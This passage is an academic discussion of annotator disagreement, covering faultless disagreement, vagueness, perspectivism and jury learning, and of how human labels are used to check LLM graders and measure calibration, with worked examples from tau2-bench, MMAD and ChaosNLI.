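Both VariErr and the individual-truth model treat a label as good if the annotator who gave it later endorses it. But endorsing one's own reason shows only consistency, so this method catches slips much better than stable misunderstandings. Suppose the premise is "Fewer than ten people came" and the hypothesis is "Fewer than five people came". An annotator chooses entailment because five is fewer than ten. She has the logic backwards. Seven people might have come, so the right label is neutral. If she makes the same mistake two months later, she will endorse her reason and the wrong label will be kept.

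An annotator's rejection of her own reason is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that her label was wrong. She may have chosen the right label and explained it badly. She also saw everyone else's reasons before judging her own, so she may have changed her mind because of a good argument or because she was outnumbered. If the guidelines were descriptive, she may have been right both times, since she could have found a post hateful in August and harmless in January and reported each reaction accurately.

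The annotators also answered a weak question. In the newspaper item, two people endorsed both the reason for neutral and the reason for contradiction. These labels exclude each other, so they can't have thought both were right on the same reading. They probably meant that they could see how someone might reach either label, which is possible even when the label is a mistake.

A reviewer can instead check the reason against the text. In the newspaper item, the highest price cannot be inferred from the lowest, so the argument for contradiction fails regardless of who endorses it. Its author was right to give it up, and the two colleagues should not have accepted it. The argument about fewer than five people fails in the same way, even if its author continues to defend it.

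In the parachute item, by contrast, neither label requires misreading the premise or making a logical mistake. Someone who chooses entailment can say that a person gliding under a parachute is coming down safely. Someone who chooses neutral can reply that the person may be paragliding for fun, and that "falling to safety" suggests an escape from danger. They disagree about how much "falling to safety" implies, which the instructions do not specify. The dataset's makers can add a rule about such implications and have annotators label the item again if they want one label, or keep the 50-50 split as the result if they want to know how people understand the sentence.

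## Disagreement in which nobody is wrong

When 100 annotators split evenly over whether a person gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety", it may be that nobody is wrong. Philosophers call a disagreement in which nobody is wrong a faultless disagreement, though some of them doubt that any exist. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, requires that A judges that p, B judges that not-p, and neither has made a mistake. In one of his examples, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks he isn't. Both know the paintings well, and nothing either could learn would give her a reason to change her mind.

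Kölbel doesn't claim that every dispute about taste is faultless. Someone who ranks two film stars by their looks may be wrong because they have forgotten what one of them looked like.

### An argument that somebody must be wrong

The three conditions conflict with two principles that sound obvious. One is that "Matisse is better" is true if and only if Matisse is better. The other is that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true. Kölbel's argument goes roughly like this:

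1. Olivia believes that Matisse is better, and Felicity believes that he is not.
2. Suppose he is better. Then Felicity's belief is not true, so she has made a mistake.
3. Suppose he is not. Then Olivia's belief is not true, so she has made a mistake.
4. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

The argument against faultless disagreement still holds if there is no fact either way about Matisse and the two suppositions therefore don't cover every possibility. Suppose that neither woman is mistaken. Then Matisse can't be better, because Felicity would be mistaken if he were. But if he isn't better, Olivia is mistaken, which contradicts the supposition.

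The argument applies equally to whether a comment is offensive, because nothing in it is specific to painting. But it assumes that a judgment true for one person is true for everyone, which rules out "Matisse is better" being true for Olivia and false for Felicity.

### Four responses

Realists accept the conclusion but add that the person who is wrong may be blameless. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends such a view, in which one party believes something false although both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. This is surely right about many factual disputes. Two careful dermatologists who see different photographs of the same mole may reach opposite diagnoses, and a biopsy can show which diagnosis was wrong. Kölbel objects that the view is puzzling for matters of taste, because Olivia and Felicity have missed no evidence and made no mistakes in reasoning.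 If the evidence didn't settle the question, a flawless thinker should have withheld judgement.

Contextualists say that the two women are talking about different things. When Olivia says "Matisse is better", she means roughly "I prefer Matisse", so both can be right. MacFarlane (2006) objects in *Relativism and Disagreement* that the women then no longer disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one says "My name is John" and the other says "My name is not John". Kölbel adds that people distinguish between a painter's being better and their preferring him. Someone who changes her mind about Matisse after a day of looking at paintings can say that on Monday she was wrong about Matisse but right about which painter she then preferred. She could not say this if the two beliefs had the same content.

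Contextualists can reply that people in one conversation share a standard and disagree about how it applies. MacFarlane grants that this helps within a conversation, but people also disagree with others they have never spoken to. One research team might conclude that an epidemic probably came from birds, while another team, unaware of the first, concludes that it probably didn't. The contextualist reply would not cover most datasets either, since annotators usually work alone.

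On the expressivist view, "Matisse is better" expresses an attitude, like a cheer, and is neither true nor false. Kölbel argues that expressivists face a dilemma. If such judgements have no logical relations, Olivia and Felicity don't contradict each other, and the view again fails to account for their disagreement. If they do have logical relations, expressivists will presumably accept that it is a mistake to judge that p if not-p, and the argument against faultless disagreement then works without the word "true". Expressivists could answer that conflicting attitudes are enough for disagreement. Two people who want different things for dinner seem to disagree, though neither has made a mistake.

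Relativists hold that Olivia accepts exactly the claim Felicity rejects, but that whether the claim is true depends on a perspective, such as a standard of taste. Kölbel, who defends this view, replaces the second principle with a weaker one, that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from your own perspective. Both women can then hold their beliefs without making a mistake. If they disagreed about how many chairs were in the room, one of them would still be wrong, because perspectives don't differ on that.

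MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, argues that Kölbel's kind of relativism is too weak, because real disagreement requires thinking that the other person is wrong. He therefore makes the accuracy of a claim depend on the taste of whoever assesses it. As a boy he called fish sticks delicious, but he no longer likes them. On his view, he was entitled to say so then but ought to take it back now.

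Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva, whose book MacFarlane is discussing, object that someone who judges other people's claims by his own taste can't treat their taste as equally valid. MacFarlane replies that someone can think a claim inaccurate and still accept that the speaker was entitled to make it. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, asks what difference this kind of relative truth makes to how people talk. The duty to retract is supposed to be one such difference, but it seems doubtful that adults who no longer like fish sticks think they have to retract their earlier praise.

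*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises the further difficulty that a faultless disagreement never requires either party to revise a belief, although disagreement normally gives people some reason to reconsider. This may be a problem for a theory of disagreement in general, but it fits matters of taste quite well. Someone who writes an answer key should become less confident that a lesion is a melanoma when a strong model gives a different answer, but meeting a person who loves sardines needn't make her less sure that she dislikes them.

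Each of the four views has problems. Dataset makers can often avoid choosing between them, because many conflicts between labels have a simpler explanation than relative truth.

### Vague boundaries

*Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a man who is 180 cm tall. People disagree about whether to call him tall, and there is no absolute answer. One way to model this is to suppose that the threshold for "tall" varies from one use to the next, following a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. About 50% of annotators would then call him tall, compared with 84% for a man of 185 cm and 16% for a man of 175 cm, even if they all agreed exactly on the heights.

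The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that there is a right answer even here. On his view, "tall" has a sharp boundary, and borderline cases are cases of unavoidable ignorance. The main argument for such a boundary uses only ordinary logic:

1. A man of 200 cm is tall, and a man of 150 cm is not.
2. Imagine a line of 501 men between them, each a millimetre shorter than the last.
3. If every tall man in the line were followed by another tall man, the man of 150 cm would be tall.
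4. So somewhere in the line a tall man stands next to a man who is not tall.

People who reject the conclusion usually have to revise logic, for example by denying that each man is either tall or not. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that defenders of sharp boundaries must make it credible that the boundaries exist and explain why nobody can find them. Williamson's explanation is that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose the boundary is at 180.3 cm and someone judges that a man of 180.4 cm is tall. If people had used "tall" slightly differently, the boundary would have been a little higher, and the same judgement would have been wrong. She was therefore right by luck and didn't know that the man was tall.

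If Williamson is right, when two annotators disagree about the man of 180 cm, one of them is mistaken, but no audit could show which. A dataset maker would still have to choose between setting a threshold, such as 183 cm, and recording the split, just as if there were no boundary.

### Disputes about words

In a story from the philosopher William James, a man runs around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether he goes round the squirrel until somebody points out that the answer depends on what "going round" means. He does if the phrase means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, to its right, behind it and to its left.

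In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers proposes testing such cases by barring the disputed word and asking whether the parties can still find something to disagree about that was part of the original dispute. Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer could still disagree, without the word "murderer", about whether he used the knife. If the parties can find nothing, the dispute was probably only about the word. Chalmers makes an exception for words so basic that no others can express the disagreement. Someone who could not use "good" or any other moral word might be unable to state a real moral disagreement.

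People may also disagree about how they ought to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this metalinguistic negotiation. Two cooks may agree on how a chili tastes, yet one calls it spicy and the other says it isn't. If they call it spicy, nobody will add more chili powder, so they are in effect negotiating over whether to add more. The stakes are higher when one official says that waterboarding is torture and another, using a narrower definition, says that it is not. Each may be right by his own definition, but they disagree about which definition the law should use.

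This analysis probably doesn't cover every dispute about values. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disagreement about values. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations (2023)* argues that they are less common than Plunkett and Sundell suppose, partly because the analysis implies that speakers don't know what they are saying. That is a fair worry about cooks, but less of a worry about people who write annotation guidelines, because their job is to decide how others should use a word.

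### "Tall", "follows from" and "offensive"

These tests give different results for three labels.

Suppose two annotators see a photograph of a man against a height chart that shows 180 cm, and only one labels him "tall". If they had to describe him without that word, they would have nothing left to disagree about. If one was comparing him with basketball players and the other with academics, the guidelines should specify the comparison group. If a coach will use the labels to choose a team, the annotators may be negotiating over whom to pick. But if one of them misread the chart as 190 cm, that annotator made an ordinary mistake.

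Declerck and colleagues give an example involving "follows from", taken from a set of faulty and ambiguous test items. Two people are discussing an author's books, and one says, "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" The hypothesis is that they have made one, and the answer key lists entailment as "false". This could mean that the hypothesis doesn't follow, which is correct, or that the premise rules it out, which depends on whether a speaker's opinion counts as establishing a fact. If two annotators had to describe the item without using "follows" or "rules out", they would probably agree that the speaker doubts there is a movie and could be wrong. Their dispute is then about which relation the label should record, and the dataset's makers can settle it with a definition. An annotator who still insists that the speaker's doubt makes a movie impossible has made a mistake in logic.

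"Offensive" is harder. Suppose Ana and Ben also disagree about whether the post about "another woman driver" is offensive. Without the word, they might still disagree about several things:

| What Ana and Ben still disagree about | What kind of disagreement it is |
|---|---|
| Whether the writer was quoting someone else in order to mock him | Factual, and one of them is wrong |
| Whether most women who read the post would feel insulted | Factual, and a survey could help to settle it |
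| Whether a website should remove posts like this | Practical, and perhaps a negotiation over the label |
| Whether it is wrong to make such a joke | Moral, and a candidate for faultless disagreement |
| Nothing | Verbal |

Only the moral question raises Kölbel's puzzle in full, and a moral realist would say that Ana or Ben is wrong even on that question. We can't tell which of these disagreements a dataset contains if it records only "offensive: yes" and "offensive: no", so a split vote alone is weak evidence that nobody made a mistake.

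### Keeping every label

Perspectivism in machine learning is the policy of keeping annotators' separate labels instead of reducing them to one. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an early case for it in "Truth Is a Lie" (2015), which lists seven "myths" about annotation, the first being that each item has one right interpretation. They argued that disagreement is often informative and can show, for example, that a sentence is unclear. Barbara Plank argues in "The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation" (2022) that such variation matters at every stage, from collecting data to training and testing.

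Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile distinguish two forms of perspectivism in "Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing" (2023). In weak perspectivism, researchers collect several labels per item but may still merge them into one. In strong perspectivism, they keep the separate labels throughout training and testing.

A method can use disagreement between annotators without being perspectivist in the strong sense. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) criticise majority voting for discarding information about disagreement. Like Dawid–Skene, their method estimates each annotator's errors, but it gives a system partial credit when the right label is uncertain. If a response has a 60% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong, it might earn 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 of a mark.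 The method still assumes that every item has one hidden level of correctness. In ratings of abusive conversations, one of the datasets the researchers use, an annotator who consistently finds more abuse than others therefore counts as strict, not as someone with a different view of abuse.

Under strong perspectivism, a system can predict how annotators' answers will be distributed. If $p_y$ is the share of annotators who chose label $y$ and $q_y$ is the share the system predicted, a simple measure of its error is

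$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_y-q_y|$$

The total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. Suppose there are two equally large groups of annotators, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other call a comment offensive. A system that predicts 50% has an error of 0 against the pooled answers, but 0.3 against each group's answers. The measured error can therefore depend heavily on whether researchers score systems against the pooled distribution or against each group's.

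Researchers can also score a system against each annotator's opinion instead of the majority's. In "The Disagreement Deconvolution" (2021), Gordon and colleagues did this by estimating each annotator's stable opinion, allowing for accidental mislabeling. On a task of detecting toxic comments, measured performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system that gives everyone the same answer cannot match every annotator when they firmly disagree with each other.

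Ordinary accuracy counts every mismatch equally, but users don't seem to. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues showed 225 people the outputs of invented classifiers that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Three were 73% accurate but made their mistakes on different kinds of sentence. Mistakes lowered perceived accuracy least when the sentence was impossible to classify, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". The writer presumably had one product in mind, so this isn't a case of faultless disagreement. People may excuse such a mistake because nobody could have known the right answer, or they may not notice it.

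### Do groups label differently?

Several large studies suggest that judgements of toxicity and offensiveness differ systematically between groups of annotators. Keeping labels separate therefore matters more than it would if annotators differed only at random.

In "Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives" (2021), Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Tuning a widely used toxicity classifier to individual raters improved its accuracy by 86% on average.

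"Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?" (Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared how African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group labelled the same 25,500 comments. The raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they rated comments about identity. Differences in what each group read can't explain this result.

D3CODE, a dataset from 2024, extends the comparison across cultures. More than 4,000 people in 21 countries judged the offensiveness of about 4,500 English sentences. Their judgments differed substantially between regions, and the differences were related to the annotators' moral values. Some of the variation may also come from differences in how well the annotators understood English.

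These differences between groups don't show that everyone is right. In "Annotators with Attitudes" (2022), Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Some of these raters may have misunderstood the dialect and so been wrong about what the posts meant.

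Group averages also predict individuals' labels poorly. "Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations" (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that variables such as age, race and political views explained less than 10% of the variation in annotations in existing datasets for subjective tasks. Taking a separate majority vote for each group would therefore still hide most of the disagreement.

### Jury learning

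Some systems have to give a single answer. In "Jury Learning" (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues describe a way to do this while making explicit whose views the answer reflects:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate any comment.
2. Let the person who runs the system specify a jury, such as twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black.
3. Draw annotators who fit this description, and predict each one's rating of the new comment.
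4. Combine the predicted ratings into a verdict, then repeat with other randomly drawn juries and report the typical result.

The jury's composition can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of a targeted group and 30% of other people would call a comment offensive. With two members of the group on a jury of twelve, the expected share of votes for "offensive" is (2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3) / 12, or about 38%. With five members, it is about 51%. When the researchers asked people with moderation experience to choose juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

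One weakness of a simulated jury is that nobody on it has seen the comment. The model might predict a person's rating badly, especially for a new kind of insult, and the person might have changed her mind after talking to the other jurors. A verdict that nobody actually voted for may also lack authority, as with Rawls's fair bets.

### Objections to perspectivism

Keeping every label also preserves careless ones. If 10% of annotators answer yes-or-no questions at random, about 5% will call even a harmless comment offensive. A system that learns the distribution will then learn to predict an offended minority that doesn't exist. Perspectivists can reply that careless labels can be removed while keeping real disagreement. Easy screening questions, repeat labelling and annotators' own reasons can expose many careless labels, but not all, so small minorities in such data deserve some suspicion.

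A more serious objection to perspectivism is that people can be wrong about facts, and whole groups can share a false belief. Suppose a chatbot recommends mixing bleach with ammonia to clean a bathroom. Someone who doesn't know that the mixture gives off poisonous gas may label the advice "safe". That label is false even if a whole group agrees on it. The best reply is to limit perspectivism to questions whose answers depend on the annotator, and to split questions that mix fact and judgment. Chemists can say whether the advice would injure anyone, while a broader panel judges how much risk a chatbot may let an informed adult take. However, annotators sometimes disagree about which part is factual.

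Other critics point out, correctly, that a website must either remove a post or leave it up, however divided opinion is. It can make that decision and still keep the individual labels. It needs them, and not only the majority label, if it wants to require a simple majority before it hides a post and a larger one before it bans the writer. Keeping them also lets it change these rules later without labelling everything again.

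Somebody also has to choose which groups to recognise and how much weight to give each. A company could pick a jury that gives it the answers it wants. Supporters of jury learning reply that majority voting makes this choice too, by giving the most weight to whichever people signed up for the work. They seem right that an explicit choice is better, because outsiders can inspect it and try other juries. But publishing a jury's composition doesn't show that it was fair. Whether the targets of an insult should get extra votes on its offensiveness is a moral and political question, and annotators can't settle it by voting because someone would first have to decide whose votes to count.

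## Human labels as the reference for graders and for confidence

Once someone has decided whose votes count, developers often also use the resulting labels to check automated graders and the confidence that systems attach to their answers. The labels then serve as a calibration reference, like the standard thermometer a laboratory uses to adjust its other thermometers.

### Correcting a grader's pass rate

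Suppose a language model grades 1,000 answers from a chatbot and passes 70% of them. People grade a sample of the same answers. The grader passes 90% of the answers that people pass (its sensitivity, $s_e$) and fails 80% of the answers that people fail (its specificity, $s_p$).

Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate. The grader's observed pass rate $p$ combines good answers that it passes with bad answers that it passes by mistake. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, we can write this as an equation and solve it for $\theta$:

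$$p = s_e\,\theta + (1-s_p)(1-\theta)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta=\frac{p+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}=\frac{0.7+0.8-1}{0.9+0.8-1}\approx 0.71$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here the grader fails about 71 good answers and passes about 57 bad ones, so its errors nearly cancel and the correction changes the result by only about one point.

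The grader's errors don't always cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a raw pass rate is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With this grader, a system with a true pass rate of 30% scores 41%, and one with a true pass rate of 95% scores 86.5%.

The correction also has a margin of error. If the sample contained 100 answers that people passed and 100 that they failed, the 95% interval around 71% runs from about 63% to 79%. If the same people had ignored the grader and graded 200 randomly chosen answers, their margin would have been about six points instead of eight, so using this grader would not reduce the amount of human grading needed.

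Lee and colleagues worked out when a grader helps. Their formula requires a grader that recognises right and wrong answers equally well to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, was good enough. A small model was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

### Where the correction breaks down

The formula divides by $J = s_e + s_p - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. When $J$ is small, the correction magnifies every error in the other numbers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 epidemiological study which found that the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

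Even an accurate grader can also overstate how often a rare event occurs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs that already had labels, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. If it called 5% of a large set similar, the rate after correcting for these errors would be only 2.1%. That correction is itself uncertain, because the specificity is based on three mistakes in 94 pairs labeled as not similar. With one mistake the corrected rate would be 4.6%, and with six it would be zero.

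The formula cannot correct the results of a grader that finds no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. The grader flagged none of them, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the observed defect rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative.

Comparing two systems is harder than scoring one, because a grader's error rates may differ between them. Suppose system A is right 70% of the time and system B 65%. The grader accepts 90% of correct answers from either system, but it rejects 80% of A's wrong answers and only 50% of B's, because B's are more persuasive. The raw pass rates are then 69% for A and 76% for B. If a developer measures the grader's error rates on A's answers and uses them to correct both scores, the results are 70% and 80%, which widens B's false lead from 7 percentage points to 10.

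Fiedler found something similar with real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one grader had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, a correction that used shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The safest remedy is to have people grade a sample of each system's answers, but this loses much of the saving from using an automated grader.

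### If the people are wrong

Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth and assume people agree or have already settled their disagreements. Their correction therefore estimates how many answers people would pass. If people make mistakes, the correction can make an accurate figure wrong.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct and a perfect grader passes exactly those 700. The people who check the grader wrongly fail 5% of the correct answers and wrongly pass 5% of the incorrect ones, so they pass 665 + 15 = 680. Measured against their verdicts, the perfect grader has a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 89.1%, and the correction changes its pass rate from 70%, which was accurate, to 68%.

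Medical researchers face this problem whenever they compare a new test with an older one that is itself imperfect. They have several ways of handling it:

- They can report less. The US Food and Drug Administration advises manufacturers to call the results "agreement" with the older test, and not sensitivity and specificity.
- They can correct for the older test's mistakes if a better method has measured them. In the example, a second use of the same formula gives (0.68 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, which is 70% again.
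- They can define the reference as a fixed combination of several tests, chosen in advance and without the new test.
- They can estimate every test's error rates together, as Walter and Irwig did for three radiologists.

The second and fourth methods usually assume that the tests make their mistakes independently. This seems doubtful for graders, because a fluent wrong answer may fool both a tired person and a language model. A grader that repeated every human mistake would appear perfect when scored against human labels.

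### Four graders on tau2-bench

Im's study of customer-service agents is a good example of checking graders against people. It used tau2-bench, a test in which an AI agent talks to simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. Im ran 2,160 conversations and scored each in four ways: with the benchmark's own key, a language model that read the transcript, the same model given the company's policy as well, and a simple rule. The rule checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change and left it alone otherwise.

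The two annotators labelled 120 conversations. They saw the policy, the transcript and the agent's changes, but no automated verdict and nothing from the benchmark's key. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on correct handling in 84% of the conversations and on the database decision in 75%. They eventually reached 74% agreement on policy compliance.

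In 11 conversations the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer was not entitled to cancel. In 55 it had done everything right. The model graders in the table read full transcripts:

| Grader | Agreement with people on the request | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
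| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's key | 82% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-4.1-mini was very reliable, in that it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same conversation twice. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's key on only 56.2% of all the conversations. By Im's figures, it passed about 97% of the conversations in which people thought the agent had handled the request correctly, and about 92% of those in which they thought it had not. That makes $J$ about 0.04. With $J$ this low, the Rogan–Gladen correction would multiply any error in the observed pass rate by more than 20, so it could not make this grader's results usable.

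The simple rule had an advantage because it used the benchmark's key to determine whether the task called for a change. But it can't check whether a change had the right content, and it missed 25 conversations in which the agent was supposed to change something but did so wrongly or at the wrong time.

The result about forbidden changes doesn't depend on the annotators' later discussion. They had independently agreed on 10 of the 11 cases, and GPT-4.1-mini passed all 10 in the main experiment, with or without the policy. The labels for policy compliance are much weaker evidence. A grader that always answered "compliant" would have matched 69% of them, and none of Im's four main graders did better. The graders may be poor at judging compliance, but the annotators disagreed on a quarter of the conversations, so unreliable labels may be part of the reason.

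### Reading the answer

A grader can also make a mistake before judging an answer, by misidentifying which answer the system gave. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) gives an example from MMAD, an industrial inspection test. The question was whether a part was defective, and the model replied, "The object is a nail." The grading program matched this reply to the option with the most similar spelling, "Yes", and marked it correct.

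Hasan and Lwowski kept five models' outputs fixed and changed only the rule for unreadable answers. On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under the spelling rule and 44.4% when unreadable answers counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B's score fell from 74.1% to 52.2%. The other three models answered with clean letters, and their scores didn't change.

To find out which rule was right, people read 110 of the unreadable answers without seeing the key or the program's verdicts, and recorded which option, if any, the model had chosen. The model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but the spelling rule marked 72% correct. The stricter rule marked 17% wrong even though the model had given the right answer in words. So neither rule's score is a good measure of how many questions the models answered correctly.

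These human labels are unusually good. Two people who labelled the same 40 answers agreed on 38, probably because they only had to judge what a short text stated. People can check whether a grader interprets answers correctly even when they can't tell whether the answers are true.

Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of answers that the program couldn't read, along with scores under at least two rules for choosing which letter counts as the answer. The share of unreadable answers would expose the problem on MMAD, but not every problem of this kind. One reasoning model gave a readable answer to every question but repeated the options while it worked, so it scored 78.4% if the program used the last letter it found and 68.9% if it used the first.

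### When more than one verdict is defensible

Checking a grader is harder when people think an answer could reasonably pass or fail. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing people to choose one verdict in such cases can make a good grader look bad.

Suppose ten people rate whether a comment is toxic. Four think only "yes" is defensible, three think only "no" is, and three would accept either. If those three choose "no" when forced to choose, the vote is six to four for "no". Now suppose a model grader produces the same mix of judgments over ten runs, but answers "yes" in the three runs where it rates both answers as defensible. Its vote is seven to three for "yes", so it fails the check against the human majority, although it differs from the people only in how it answers when either label is acceptable.

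The six-to-four vote doesn't show that anyone was undecided, because all six people who voted "no" might have been sure. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover this information from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do when several verdicts fit. They recommend letting people mark every verdict they find defensible, or adding an option such as "maybe". A website can then set its own rule for doubtful comments. If it removes any comment that at least half of the raters could accept as toxic, it will remove this one, because seven of the ten could.

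In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, the usual method chose graders that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings. Some of the evidence depends on assumptions. One set of toxicity ratings contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. In an earlier version of the paper, the best grader for deciding whether to remove comments was Claude Sonnet 3.5 if that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small if it was 30% or more.

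Annotator disagreement also affects how the graded systems rank. Bonagiri and colleagues tested whether their partial-credit method gives the same ranking when some annotators are left out. Partial credit gave the most stable ranking on MT-Bench, where annotators were unanimous on only 17% of responses. On a set of abusive conversations, where they were unanimous on 78%, partial credit and majority voting gave identical rankings. On a small set of medical summaries, partial credit was slightly less stable than majority voting. The test measures only how reliable a ranking is, so a stable ranking could still be wrong.

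### Confidence when people disagree

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, 80% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

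Suppose 60% of annotators call each of 100 comments offensive, and a model gives the label "offensive" a probability of 0.6 every time. The majority label is always "offensive", so the model's preferred answer is right 100% of the time, but its confidence is only 60%. Its calibration error is 0.4, which makes it look badly underconfident. Yet its probabilities exactly match the split among annotators. To reduce its calibration error to zero, the model would have to raise its probability to 1, even though 40% of annotators disagree with the label.

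In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed that this happens with real data. They used ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, and imagined a perfect classifier that always predicts the exact share of people who chose each label. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary language model.

They then applied temperature scaling, a common remedy that uses a single adjustment to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This made RoBERTa's probabilities nearly right on average, cutting its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but left them wrong for most individual items. The average distance between its probabilities and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before matched almost exactly.

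Baan and colleagues propose using total variation distance to measure, for each item, how far the model's probabilities are from the shares of people choosing each label. They also suggest checking whether the model ranks the labels as people do, and whether its probabilities are as spread out as people's labels. These measures need many annotators. If 60% of a population would say "yes" and only five people label each item, a model that gives exactly 0.6 will appear wrong by 0.17 on average, because five people are a poor sample. With 100 people, the figure is about 0.04. Careless labels also distort the shares, and adding annotators won't remove that error.

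*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) develops the same idea by distinguishing calibration to the "voted label" from calibration to the "true label", which it defines as a label drawn at random from the distribution of annotators' answers. The distinction is useful, but "true label" is an unfortunate name because a randomly chosen annotator may be wrong.

The usual measure isn't meaningless, either. It tests how well a model predicts the majority vote, which is a reasonable thing to want. For one of the 100 comments, the right probability depends on the question:

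| Question | Right probability | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Will the next annotator say "yes"? | 0.60 | Separate answers |
| Will most of a new panel of five say "yes"? | 0.68 | Votes of five-person panels |
| Will most of a new panel of 101 say "yes"? | 0.98 | Votes of large panels |
| Is "yes" true? | The shares alone can't tell us | Other evidence, if there is a fact to find |

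A patient who hears that 60% of doctors would call a spot melanoma still doesn't know the probability that it is cancer, which is what matters. That probability also depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions being examined. In Hekler's study, half of the lesions were melanomas, and when most dermatologists voted "melanoma" they were right 66% of the time. If they voted equally well in a clinic where only 5% of the lesions were melanomas, a majority for "melanoma" would be right only about 9% of the time, because there would be many more moles to mistake for one.

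A single probability can also leave it unclear why a model is uncertain. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) discusses two possible interpretations of a model spreading its probability evenly over all the answers. People may find all of them plausible, or the model's prediction may be unreliable. A system could distinguish these cases by reporting its estimate of the human split and its confidence in that estimate. Asking another moderator will add little if the system is 95% sure that people divide about evenly over a comment. But if it gives 50% because it doesn't recognise the slang, a moderator who does might resolve the uncertainty.
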